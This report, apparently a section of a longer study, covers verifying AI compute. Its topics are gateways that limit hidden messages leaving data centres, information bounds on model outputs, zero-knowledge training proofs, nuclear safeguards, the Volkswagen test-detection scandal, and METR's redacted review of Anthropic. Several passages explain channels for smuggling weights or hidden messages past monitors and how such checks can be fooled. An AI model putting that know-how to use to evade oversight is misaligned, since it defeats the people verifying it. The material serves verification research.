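The fingerprinting paper by Cankaya and colleagues specifies the equipment for a whole data centre. Its "Secure Gateway Device" would handle all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash the contents and remove ways for the developer to hide a message, such as in freely chosen numbers in the packet headers or in the exact time each packet leaves.

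The gateway replaces the free numbers with random ones that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the developer commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the gateway compares them digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number randomly.

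The paper estimates the traffic for 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs. If each produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes, the data centre sends out 40 gigabytes per second. Over a year, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic, and the verifier up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Disks for the developer's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These are upper bounds, since the developer could compress the data or put more tokens in each message.

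Larger messages also make it harder for the verifier to recover the developer's text from the hashes. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a hash that covers many messages.

Affordable hardware could compute the hashes. A configurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its circuits, which is more than the 320 gigabits per second the data centre sends out. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers on 100-gigabit links, and stock exchanges already use network taps to monitor trading.

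Nobody has built the complete gateway, though the researchers expect that a few engineers could build a small demonstration device in a few months. Their only working version is a Python simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the data centre in their example. Their estimates of how much hidden information could still get through are therefore calculations, not test results. For example, a developer with 200,000 GPUs might send about one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures, though the text the model writes is a far bigger problem.

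### Measuring unexplained information

A language model's answers could contain a hidden message, and a gateway cannot erase the answers because customers want to read them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proposes a way to limit how much such a message could contain. The verifier records commitments to all the traffic and later picks an output at random. The developer must then show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. Any part of the output that the calculation does not predict might belong to a hidden message.

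Information theory offers a way to measure this. If the recomputed model gives a token a probability of *p*, the token contains −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of unexplained information. Suppose the courier firm's chatbot writes "Your parcel will arrive in 12 minutes", and the recomputed model gives "minutes" a probability of 0.99. That token could hide only 0.014 bits of a message. If the chatbot had written "12 lanterns", and the model gave "lanterns" a probability of 1 in 1,024, that token could hide 10 bits, enough to pick one of 1,024 messages agreed in advance. A reply with 99 tokens as predictable as "minutes" and one "lanterns" could hide about 11 bits in total.

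Honest chatbots also write unlikely words, because they usually choose each token partly at random. The verifier can allow for this if the developer has to use random numbers that the verifier can reproduce, since rerunning the model will then usually produce the same token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this kind to limit the information an attacker could hide in a model's outputs to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token.

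That is still too much for a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second at this rate. At that speed, the developer could copy out a hidden one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the chips are fully busy and the developer controls every answer, but even a tenth of that speed would be enough to copy out the model within a month.

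The remaining 0.1 bits exist mainly because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences between the original calculation and the repeat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that this tolerance is unnecessary. Inference programs generally give identical results under identical conditions, so the developer only has to record those conditions. They include the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has in this way reproduced the arithmetic of a model with 4 billion weights, but his program is not yet optimised for speed.

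The ICML proposal considers three ways to repeat the calculation without exposing secrets. The developer could repeat it in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could repeat it in an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

Limiting how much information can leave a data centre also does not limit how much harm that information can do. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a channel with negligible capacity may be enough to select a damaging outcome. A hidden courier model trained on hospital deliveries, for example, would need to send only one bit to tell the firm whether to bid for a hospital contract. A tight limit would prevent the firm from copying out the model or serving many customers with it, but not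 from getting answers to a few valuable questions.

### Computation that never leaves the data centre

A tap cannot detect a training run whose results stay inside the data centre. The developer could bring in data through the monitored cables, train a hidden model, and keep the weights on its own disks until the agreement ended. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages entering the data centre, and they acknowledge that the verifier needs other evidence of how busy the chips were.

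Some of that evidence could come from replay. If the verifier knows how much computation the declared work took, it can compare that amount with what the chips could have done in the same time. It can also compare power use. If a machine draws 1,000 watts and repeating its declared work takes 950, at most 50 watts are left for hidden work. Kimpson notes that estimates of hidden computation from power use become much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work.

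His monitor of the current flowing into a GPU can also detect undeclared work, whether or not it is training. When he ran an undeclared program that had nothing to do with AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. A developer who forgets to declare a harmless maintenance program will therefore set off a nearly continuous alarm.

The verifier could also wipe the chips' memory by filling all the available space with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces and timing the answers. A machine that had kept a hidden model would not have room for all the random data. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that the developer could not copy out a new checkpoint in time. But Cankaya estimates that, for a large group of chips, wiping the working memory takes tens of minutes and wiping the disks takes hours. Wiping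 every few minutes would therefore need much faster methods, or would leave no time for permitted work.

The same post suggests reducing hidden information in outputs to below 0.01% of the maximum, to stop developers from moving the results of secret reinforcement learning between machines. At that level, a terabyte would take about four and a half months to leave the 200,000-GPU data centre. Its guess is that either measure would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI greatly sped up their research, a possibility that is hard to dismiss in 2026.

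*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference can be divided among separate compartments of a data centre but frontier training cannot, because the chips used for training have to work together. A verifier who confirmed that the compartments were separate could therefore rule out frontier training without learning what the chips were computing. The compartments would have to be small and well isolated, since methods such as DiLoCo let chips train a model together with less communication.

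### Proving a frontier training run

The proposals for hashing and predicting outputs focus on finished models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead apply network monitoring to training and combine it with zero-knowledge proofs. Their design, released in June 2026, covers the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token.

Zero-knowledge proofs are normally far too slow for this. The proposal saves most of the work by having the developer repeat a chosen update on its ordinary chips, while the proof covers only randomly selected numbers from that update. This makes the proof roughly 100,000 times smaller than one that covers every multiplication.

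Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the starting weights, the data, and a specification of every calculation in an update. The specification stays private. The developer can also commit to limits, such as a maximum number of operations.

The first proof, the genesis proof, ties these commitments to a real computation. The courier's regulator would choose random deliveries from the committed list, and the firm would run one update on them from the starting weights of 2.0 and 1.0. The firm would then prove that the deliveries came from the list and that the update followed the specification.

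During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results, and a tap hashes the messages between machines. Suppose chips A and B are in different machines, and the batch includes the delivery of 3 km with 4 stops. Chip A multiplies 3 by its weight of 2.0 and sends the result, 6, to chip B, and the tap records a hash of that message. If the regulator later challenges this update, the firm must prove that a distance from its committed data, multiplied by the committed weight, gives 6, and that 6 matches the tap's record. If the firm had instead trained on a delivery of 8 km, chip A would have sent 16, and the tap would have recorded a hash of 16.

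For a large model, the verifier checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries in each table of results. If the developer falsified 1% of a table's entries, the checks would miss it about once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries. If it falsified 0.01%, they would miss it 63% of the time.

Rules that limit total computation are well suited to this kind of check. Each proof adds the operations in its update to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit. If the developer trained on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks would detect this with probability 1 − *α*<sup>−*Q*</sup>. Seven checks would have a 99% chance of detecting twice the declared amount, and 49 checks would have the same chance of detecting 10% more than declared. A tap that counts messages would also detect extra updates.

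*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that developers can combine the proofs for separate updates into one certificate for the whole training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their certificate to be about 200 kilobytes.

### What the researchers measured

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making updates exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% more training time | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100s |
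| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Total burden on the developer | About 2–10% | Estimated for Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights |
| Proving one full update | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated |
| All proofs for a run costing $100 million | About $326,000 | Calculated |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months, or mid-2029 | Forecast |

Only the first row is a direct measurement, and it concerns repeatable training, not the proofs. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The researchers call producing one their highest-risk milestone, and they would have to redesign the scheme if it proved impossible. Their title says that verification "is possible", but so far they have only argued in detail that it should be.

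### Repeatable training and frozen software

The scheme needs honest updates to give exactly the same result every time. The overhead of this rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so it might be higher for a developer that trains on longer texts. When several chips share each matrix, as they often do in large runs, they also have to exchange results, and the best repeatable method that the researchers tested for this reduced the speed of the links by 64%. The researchers propose a custom program to avoid this and expect the effect on a whole run to be small, but have tested neither. However, according to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek has released repeatable software for a frontier model and reports very little slowdown.

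Hardware also makes occasional silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of them in a training run the size of Llama 3.1's, and a single error looks the same as deliberate tampering. They list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

The scheme also freezes much of the developer's software, because the specification fixes the type of chip, the versions of important programs and the order of additions. If a faster version of a program came out halfway through a run, the developer would presumably have to do without it or make a new commitment. The tap has a related problem, because NVIDIA's communication software does not guarantee a stable format for the messages between chips. The researchers suggest maintaining a fixed version of that software, adding a small program that translates the messages into a standard format, or persuading NVIDIA to support a stable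 mode.

They also point out that the same program would check the proofs for every model, so a new model would need only a new specification. This helps the verifier more than the developer. The estimated burden of 2–10% covers slower computation, but not the improvements a developer gives up by freezing its software. In a fast-moving field, losing those improvements could easily be a larger burden than the slowdown.

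The tap also cannot record messages between chips in the same machine. If chips A and B were in one server, it would miss the number 6. The proposed remedy is trusted execution on the GPU, but current chips cannot provide this in the necessary form, and it would again require trusting the chipmaker. The scheme does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Developers increasingly depend on these methods, so the design would need several extensions before it could cover a typical frontier model.

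### Hidden sites and switching chips off

In the forum discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that Cankaya's scheme fails if a government can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The reader argued that both sides need, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but called it out of scope and said the solutions are more political than technical.

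*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, some of them with existing hardware.

The simplest fallback is to switch chips off under inspection. Inspectors would watch the operator disconnect the machines, then seal the power connections and return at random times to check the seals and the electricity meters. A chip without power cannot train anything, so nobody would have to interpret its traffic or trust its firmware. This method could be used until taps and evaluation environments were ready, or during a dispute over a mismatch that neither side could explain. But it would also stop all permitted work on those chips, so a developer would probably accept it only for part of its fleet or for a short time.

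## Nuclear safeguards and Volkswagen: instruments in the inspected party's hands

Nuclear inspectors routinely seal equipment and come back later to check the seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states have declared all their nuclear material and have not diverted any of it to forbidden military uses. Its inspectors are on site only some of the time, so its cameras and detectors work mostly unattended in buildings that the inspected party controls, much as a weight monitor would. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had agreements for such checks in mid-2025.

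### Seals, cameras and detectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts with bookkeeping. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. The IAEA's handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), describes the methods. Inspectors count items to check whether any, such as a fuel rod, are missing. They weigh items or measure their radiation, usually to within a few per cent, to check whether somebody has removed part of the contents. To find small amounts disappearing over a long period, they send samples to a laboratory that can measure them to better than 1%.

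Seals and cameras preserve this knowledge between visits. If inspectors measured 10 kg of plutonium in a container in March, and the container and its seal are intact in June, they have good reason to believe the 10 kg is still there.

The agency's traditional seal is a metal cap that closes a loop of wire. The agency photographs the random scratches and solder smears inside each cap before use, then compares them with the photographs when an inspector brings the seal back. It has typically checked about 20,000 of these seals a year, but is now replacing them with a type that inspectors can check on the spot. An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records every opening of the loop. If anyone opens the seal's housing, it erases its secret keys.

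A seal provides evidence of entry but does not prevent it. It also covers only the opening it closes, so the agency scans some containers with a laser and compares their surfaces with earlier scans to look for cuts and new welds.

Cameras must cover the whole area of interest and shoot often enough to photograph a moving object at least twice, which shows its direction. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers each plausible route out with two devices that work on different principles, so that a single failure or act of tampering would not disable both.

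Radiation detectors can track material through a plant. At CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that operators refuel while it is running, detectors count the spent fuel bundles as they leave the core. Another monitor shows whether any spent fuel has left through openings outside the normal route. Covering the exits this way is practical because fuel bundles are bulky and radioactive and the building has few exits.

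The agency also reported that the equipment was available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. A weight monitor would need similar reliability if the verifier wanted to treat unexplained gaps as violations, because if innocent failures were frequent, a developer could plausibly blame any gap on a fault.

All of this depends on the host state's cooperation. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) explains that the agency may install its own cameras and seals only where its detailed arrangements with the state provide for them. In Ukraine, instruments helped the agency keep track of material at plants that inspectors had trouble reaching. Iran, however, has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).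 The agency has been unable to verify the state of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it should check every month under its own guidelines. By November 2026, that gap had lasted about 17 months, and better cameras would not have prevented it.

### Signed data and shared instruments

The agency protects an instrument's readings in two main ways. It puts the equipment in a tamper-evident enclosure, which it calls "tamper-indicating", and it has the instrument sign its data. The signature lets the agency confirm which sensor produced a reading and when, and that nobody has changed the reading since. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, add that the instrument must sign the data before an adversary can alter them. If the data travel along an exposed cable before they are signed, the signature cannot reveal changes made in the cable.

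Some plants are so automated, and their instruments so expensive, that the agency shares equipment with the operator. At one plant, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder as it moves through the process. This arrangement is the closest nuclear equivalent of a monitor that runs on the developer's own machines.

Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Zendel, of the IAEA, assume an adversary that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, can make exact counterfeits of the enclosures, and has full physical access to everything outside them. Liu and Sharma assume a much weaker adversary for Training Witnesses, a trainer with only user-level control of the computer.

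Operators often resent this and ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would often let operators alter the equipment or the data, which would undermine the agency's independence. Unless the agency's head directs otherwise, they write, "the partner must be viewed as a potential adversary". They add that without adequate precautions, the agency's only valid answer is "I don't know" when somebody asks whether anyone has ever tampered with its data.

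The operator may not open a shared instrument unless the agency is present, and the agency must approve and install every software update. The operator must also declare how much material it has before it sees the instrument's reading. Every measurement contains some error, and an operator who knew the reading could adjust the declaration to fit it. The replay schemes apply the same principle by making a developer commit to its checkpoints before anyone chooses which ones to check.

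Tolk and Merkle note that these rules limit the operator's ability to repair and maintain its own hardware. Adding protection to a finished instrument is also expensive and sometimes impossible, so Tolk and Zendel want the agency involved from the start of the design. Adding a trustworthy weight monitor to AI chips already in use may be difficult for the same reason.

The agency may still use data from unprotected instruments as additional information, to see whether they are consistent with what it knows from other sources. A weight monitor that runs in the developer's environment without protection against its host would be sensibly used the same way. The verifier would have a reason to investigate if the monitor's log conflicted with other evidence, though agreement would prove little.

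### A warhead detector that both sides can trust

Inspecting nuclear warheads is harder because the host cannot let the inspector see the full radiation measurements, which could reveal how the weapon works. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the two kinds of assurance that such a measurement requires. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the device's readings are true, and certification gives the host confidence that the device does not reveal secrets. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), certification must also establish that the device is safe to use near a nuclear weapon.

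A common solution is an information barrier, which encloses the detector and its electronics and releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. The barrier protects the host well, but it hides most of the evidence that the inspector could use to check the answer. A developer that lets a monitor read its secret weights but release only a verdict would create the same problem for its verifier.

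Each side would also like to be the last to examine the device in private. If the host goes last, the inspector may suspect that it has altered the result. If the inspector goes last, the host may suspect a hidden transmitter. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose building several identical copies to avoid this:

1. The two sides design the device together.
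2. The host examines and certifies all the copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home. Any others remain under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspector examines the second copy at home, and may take it apart.
5. Both sides test the first copy and then use it on the warhead.

The host has examined the device that measures its warhead, and the inspector has examined another copy. The host could not tell in advance which copy would be used for which purpose. Suppose there are ten copies, and the host has altered some of them to give false answers. The deception succeeds only if the inspector measures the warhead with an altered copy and takes home an unaltered one. The host's best chance is 28%, which it gets by altering five. If the inspector takes home three copies, all three must be unaltered for the deception to succeed. The host's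 best chance then falls to 13%, which it gets by altering two, and there is a 53% chance that the inspector takes home at least one altered copy. These figures assume that the inspector's laboratory would recognise an altered copy, and that nobody can tamper with the chosen device between its selection and its use.

MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood" and that it could become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both sides want the treaty to work. Each side can veto the design, and a host that abuses its position knows it will be the inspector on the next visit. That deterrent would also apply to two governments inspecting each other's data centres, but not to an AI company, which does not inspect its regulator.

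*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* instead has the host supply the hardware that handles the secret measurements and the inspector supply the firmware that runs on it. Each side also has its own separate component for receiving the non-secret result.

Another approach keeps the secret out of the result. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a way to compare a warhead with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. The host preloads each detector with a "negative" of the neutron count it expects. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 1,000 counts at a certain point, and the agreed total is 5,000. The host secretly preloads both detectors with 4,000. If both end at 5,000, the inspector learns that the two objects match, but not that either produced 1,000 counts.

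A fake that added 1,300 counts would need a detector preloaded with 3,700. But the inspector decides at random, just before the test, which detector goes with which object. A host who had prepared one detector for the fake would have a 1 in 2 chance of being caught in one test, and a 31 in 32 chance over five independent tests. This procedure is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. The inspector still needs a good reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine.

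Testing a warhead detector is also difficult because the host may know when a test is taking place. Inspectors would like to slip in an object with known properties and check the device's answer, but MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how they could do this without the host knowing which object it was. If the host knows about the test, a correct answer is weak evidence about what the device will do at other times.

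### Volkswagen's emissions tests

US regulators made this mistake with diesel cars. Their laboratory tests ran a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds and measured how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs, it produced. Volkswagen controlled the software that managed the engine and exhaust treatment. In many of its diesel models, the software recognised the test conditions and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test.

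The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The engineers published their results in May 2014. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road | Road result compared with the limit |
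|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | About 0.65–1.5 g/km | 15–35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | About 0.2–0.9 g/km | 5–20 times |

A third car, made by BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so it was hard to blame the other two cars' results on the equipment or on road testing itself.

Even so, it took another 16 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. Its notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States and put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen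 then disclosed that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The regulators had tested real cars with instruments that worked correctly, but they had wrongly assumed that a car behaves on the road as it does in the laboratory. The EPA responded by adding tests that manufacturers could not predict. Shavit's proposal to log weights at random moments has the same purpose.

The road tests revealed a large discrepancy but did not explain it, so Volkswagen could keep proposing innocent causes. A verifier who finds that a replayed training segment does not match the record would be in a similar position. The regulators finally got an answer because they could keep new cars off the market. The verifier would probably need comparable power, such as withholding approval for a model until the developer explains the mismatch.

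### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Volkswagen researchers had advantages that an outsider studying AI training would not. Anyone can rent a car and attach a measuring device to its exhaust pipe. Two cars were enough to raise suspicion about hundreds of thousands, because a manufacturer installs much the same software in every car of a model. Training runs differ, so checking one reveals little about the next. Outsiders can test a released model, but the results are only indirect evidence of how the developer trained it. They may never get access to a model kept for internal use.

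If someone removes 10 kg of plutonium from a store under nuclear inspection, the store contains 10 kg less, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged. An intact seal on a disk can show that nobody has changed the weights since the inspector left, but not that there was only one copy when the inspector arrived. AI chips are easier to count and seal than weights, but a working chip may train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next without any visible change.

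Forbidden nuclear work also tends to look different from permitted work. At some enrichment plants, a monitor measures radiation from the gas in the pipes to confirm that the uranium is not highly enriched, as weapons material usually is. Inspectors also collect environmental samples, in which a tiny trace of nuclear material can reveal undeclared work. A training run leaves no such residue. Chip counters can often distinguish training from other work, but their readings would look much the same whether the courier firm trained a model on hospital deliveries or one of the same size on restaurant deliveries.

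Gaps in the record are also harder to repair in AI training than in nuclear safeguards. If a camera fails, inspectors can measure the uranium again. Computing time leaves no material to measure, so if a weight monitor fails for a week, the verifier can replay only what the developer declares.

AI software also changes faster than the machinery in a nuclear plant. The agency tests a new unattended monitoring system for at least 90 days before installing it in a plant, where it may then work for years. A developer may revise its training code many times in 90 days, so a verifier that had to approve each version would need to work far faster than nuclear inspectors normally do.

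## METR's assessment of Anthropic from data the company supplied

Nuclear inspectors install their own sealed cameras and detectors, but nobody is publicly known to have done anything similar at a frontier AI company. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what the company gives them to learn what happens inside it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, relied mostly on information from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

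Anthropic controlled the measurements and much of what METR could publish about them, so the case raises the same problems of fidelity and reporting as a training-time weight monitor. However, METR had no such monitor and was not checking a rule about training.

### What Anthropic provided

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes metrics on pretraining (a model's initial training) and reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future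 model.

Almost all of this evidence came from Anthropic, whose staff kept the records and gave the interviews. Anthropic also influenced what METR could examine. The plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check was the closest the plan came to testing coverage, because measuring the share of chips used for safety work requires accounting for what the company's chips were doing.

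An outsider can check a finished model more directly. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all of which Anthropic supplied. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. If a company reports a false score, an evaluator with access to the model can repeat the test and may notice the difference, but there is no such test for last year's compute records.

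### An estimate of about two

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR described its uncertainty as high and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

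Estimates like this can be sensitive to errors in older data. Suppose a company's index stood at 100 two years ago, 110 one year ago and 129 today. It rose by 10 points in the first year and 19 in the second, so progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If the middle score should have been 112, the increases were 12 and 17, and the ratio falls to 1.4. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to one wrong score, but a consistent error in the older scores could have the same effect. The confidence interval would not reflect that error, because it is calculated as if the scores were correct.

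METR did find a discrepancy of about this size. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR left both possibilities open.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

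The inside access helped. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. That argument is much harder to defend given the unreleased models' scores, which an outsider could get only from Anthropic.

### What METR saw and what readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

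| Evidence | Seen by METR | Available to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | Scores, including those of unreleased models | METR's estimates and how they vary with the method |
| Staff interviews | About fifteen | Some of METR's findings |
| Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress | Yes | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Private version | Public version |
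| Division of compute between capabilities and safety | No conclusion, because Anthropic dropped the check | No |

The redactions matter even to a reader who trusts METR completely. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same figures.

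METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. This is rather like the chained record in Training Witnesses, which shows that an entry is missing without revealing its contents. Such disclosures also let readers compare reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers have to take much less on trust than they do with the November assessment.

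Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a more general reason for relying on outside evaluators. Some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. The evaluator acts somewhat like the information barrier around a warhead detector.

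METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. This gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, and readers who cannot see the evidence will find it hard to tell whether it did.

The UK House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but said the information was too sensitive to provide. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity might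 justify not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Anthropic's argument against publishing the redacted passages is plausible. If they describe how to improve models faster, publishing them could speed up the race that worries METR. The argument is weaker against showing them confidentially to members of parliament, who do not train AI models, although a document can leak. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the rest.

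Readers also can't tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead over its competitors, because either aim could justify the same deletion. Someone with the full text can at least try to judge. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted copy of the report and assessed the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not make such a judgment about the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research.

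### The August risk report

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare what the company told the public with what it believed. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

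The public wording was compatible with both 1.97 and 1.2. Similarly, a regulator who receives only a weight monitor's verdict, such as "below the limit", could not tell whether the developer was about to exceed it, even if the verdict was accurate.

Before METR published its findings, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* raised the possibility of selective disclosure. It found the August report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

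In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

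METR's main estimate does not by itself show whether Anthropic's August statement was wrong. The estimate compares Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, whatever the cause, while the August statement, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it, compared the speed of research with and without AI. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. On this rough calculation, AI speeds up the work by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). METR's uncertainty range includes figures above and below two, and the evidence that might narrow it is mostly redacted.

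### Errors an auditor can find in company data

A reviewer can find a company's mistakes in data the company supplied. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. It also objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and judged the evidence too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

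Checking a company's summary against its data, like replaying a training run, tests whether the conclusions follow from the records. The records themselves may still be wrong, even if nobody intended to mislead. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks. An auditor who relied on Anthropic's own account during those months would probably have missed the gap too.

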